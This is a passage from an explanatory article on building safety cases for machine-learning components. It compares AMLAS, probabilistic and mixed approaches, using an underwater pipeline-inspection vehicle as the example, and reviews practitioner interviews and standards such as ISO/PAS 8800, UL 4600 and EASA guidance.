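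Paterson and colleagues describe a hazard that emerged after doctors began using a prostate cancer tool that had been through AMLAS. The tool could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. A count of correct diagnoses would include each of these cases as a success. The original AMLAS analysis had also missed the hazard, but the team could use the process to add it and trace its consequences.

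Both approaches are hard to apply when the component can change without warning. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes applications built on another company's language model, which that company may update at any time. The application's owner cannot freeze the version that the safety case describes. The owner needs a contract that guarantees notice of updates, or a fixed set of tests run daily, before either kind of case is worth writing.

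### Two acceptance criteria in one case

A mixed case can divide its top claim into two parts. The first is that, with a stated confidence, the failure probability is below a fixed limit. The second is that the developers have reduced the risk to a level as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

Neither claim implies the other. If the underwater vehicle's detector meets its limit but a cheap lens wiper would halve its mistakes in murky water, then without the wiper it satisfies the first claim but not the second. A detector that still makes a dangerous mistake in 1 encounter in 500 after every affordable improvement satisfies only the second claim, so the vehicle should not dock alone.

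The division also shows where each piece of evidence belongs:

- Decisions made during training, and the internal tests that guided them, support the ALARP claim. They cannot establish the failure probability, because the team used those tests to improve the network.
- The final test supports the claim about the limit. If the team uses its results to improve the detector, it needs new test data.
- The specification and the monitoring in service support both claims. The specification defines what counts as a dangerous mistake, and monitoring can reveal either a change in use or an affordable new safeguard.

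The AMLAS stages can provide most of the ALARP argument, while the probabilistic method provides the limit and the test. The team could record the cost and effect of each measure to decide when to stop improving the detector. For example, if three rounds of extra training data cut the error rate by 40%, 15% and 1%, a fourth round is hard to justify, but a better camera might still be justified.

Making two claims doesn't double the testing, since AMLAS requires a verification stage anyway. The main additions are a sample from real use and the argument for the limit. For a component that can injure someone, those are the parts that a purely qualitative case is most likely to lack.

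### What practitioners trust

For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who had worked on real cases. All 19 relied on review by other people. Twelve had used defeaters (recorded objections), and nine had used checklists. Only two had applied a quantitative confidence method to a real system.

Thirteen people viewed quantitative confidence methods negatively. Some doubted that the methods work, or that anyone could choose the input numbers reliably. One imagined having to explain to a regulator where an 86% confidence figure came from. Another view was that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number", because managers who trust numbers elsewhere in engineering may trust this one too.

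The interviews are weak evidence against a probabilistic safety claim. The researchers asked about scores for confidence in an argument. An engineer can reject those scores and still depend on measured failure rates, which the question did not cover. Eleven of the 13 critics knew of the methods but had never used them on a real system. The researchers also recruited from their own professional contacts, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

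The study does suggest practical problems for either kind of case. Thirteen participants named extra work as an obstacle, and 12 named poor guidance. Only six said they had used the results of a confidence assessment to support a decision to deploy a system. A team should therefore find out whether the person who approves deployment will use a bound before spending months refining it.

The qualitative methods also had critics. One participant thought that the profession relies too heavily on peer review, and only five participants described reviews that test each step of the argument. One organisation that used defeaters found about 25 problems that its earlier safety cases had missed, around a dozen of them hard to fix. But no one knows when to stop looking for defeaters, and Diemert and colleagues report that teams can inflate confidence by rewriting ordinary claims as objections and then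 answering them.

For the underwater vehicle, a good compromise is to let reviewers challenge the pmi calculation with defeaters instead of assigning a confidence score to every claim. A defeater such as "all the footage is from summer" is useful against both probabilistic and qualitative cases, and reviewers can understand it without a formula.

### What rules and standards require

The main documents on machine learning in vehicles and aircraft require an argument or a body of evidence, but they leave most numerical limits to the developer or the regulator.

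| Document | What it requires | Place of a number |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448, for hazards in cars that work as designed | Tests of known hazardous scenarios and a search for unknown ones | Expected: an estimate of the remaining risk, with no universal limit |
| ISO/PAS 8800, for AI in road vehicles | Safety requirements, data controls and an assurance argument for the AI system | Allowed: the developer sets targets for the application |
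| UL 4600, for autonomous products | A safety case, with indicators that show whether its claims still hold in use | Required for the indicators, absent as a general pass mark |
| European aviation guidance on machine learning | Evidence on learning, data, explainability and human oversight | Required: a bound on how well the model generalises |
| California's rules for driverless trucks | Test driving before deployment | Required: test miles, but no failure probability |

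Paterson and colleagues list ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, among the industry guidance that AMLAS has supported. Both emphasize tracing requirements from the vehicle down to the model and its data. UL 4600 lists the subjects that a safety case must address. Diemert and colleagues found that practitioners use it as a checklist, but completing the checklist does not show that the answers are good.

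The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) goes further towards requiring numerical evidence. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes EASA's first usable guidance, which covered "Level 1" applications, in which machine learning assists a person. A second edition in 2024 added applications in which people and machines work as a team. Applicants have to provide a quantifiable generalisation bound, which is a limit on how much worse a model may do on new data than on the data used to develop it. Such bounds assume that both sets of data come from the same distribution, and for large networks they are often too loose to be useful. EASA began turning the guidance into formal rules with a proposal in November 2025, and the public consultation ran until February 2026.

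California's mileage requirement is easy to enforce because it sets a fixed amount of testing, but the results are hard to interpret. A million test miles without a serious crash would support, at 95% confidence, a rate of no more than about one such crash per 330,000 miles, if the truck and its routes stayed the same. A company that completes the required miles still needs an argument about what the testing shows.

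None of these documents was written for an underwater inspection vehicle. The vehicle's operator could use ISO/PAS 8800 or AMLAS as a guide, but would have to agree on the tolerable risk with the pipeline's owner, the insurer and any regulator responsible for the site.

### Choosing by data, harm and stability of use

The choice should depend mainly on three facts. The first is whether the team has enough data from real use, alone or combined with well-supported prior evidence, to test the limit. The second is whether a mistake could kill someone or cause a major spill. The third is whether the site, season and software will stay much the same for as long as the claim has to hold.

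The published underwater vehicle example has only simulated data, and the vehicle's use would vary from site to site. If it inspects an empty, disused pipe, the potential harm is limited, so a supervised trial is reasonable. Next to a live gas pipeline, the operator should not let the detector control the approach without an independent safeguard, however good the AMLAS documents look.

| Data from real use | Possible harm | Use | Recommended case |
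|---|---|---|---|
| Enough | Limited | Stable | Probabilistic, from direct testing, with AMLAS checks on labels and deployment |
| Enough | Limited | Changing | Probabilistic, with a separate error rate for each condition and monitoring of the mix |
| Enough | Severe | Stable | Mixed, with both acceptance criteria and independent verification |
| Enough | Severe | Changing | Mixed, with use restricted to conditions that the data cover |
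| Scarce | Limited | Stable | AMLAS, with the measured error rate stated and a plan to collect usage data |
| Scarce | Limited | Changing | AMLAS with Waterloo-style limits on environmental change, starting with supervised use |
| Scarce | Severe | Stable | Mixed, with the numerical claim resting on an independent safeguard that engineers can verify |
| Scarce | Severe | Changing | None that would justify autonomous use yet; run the detector in shadow mode and collect data |
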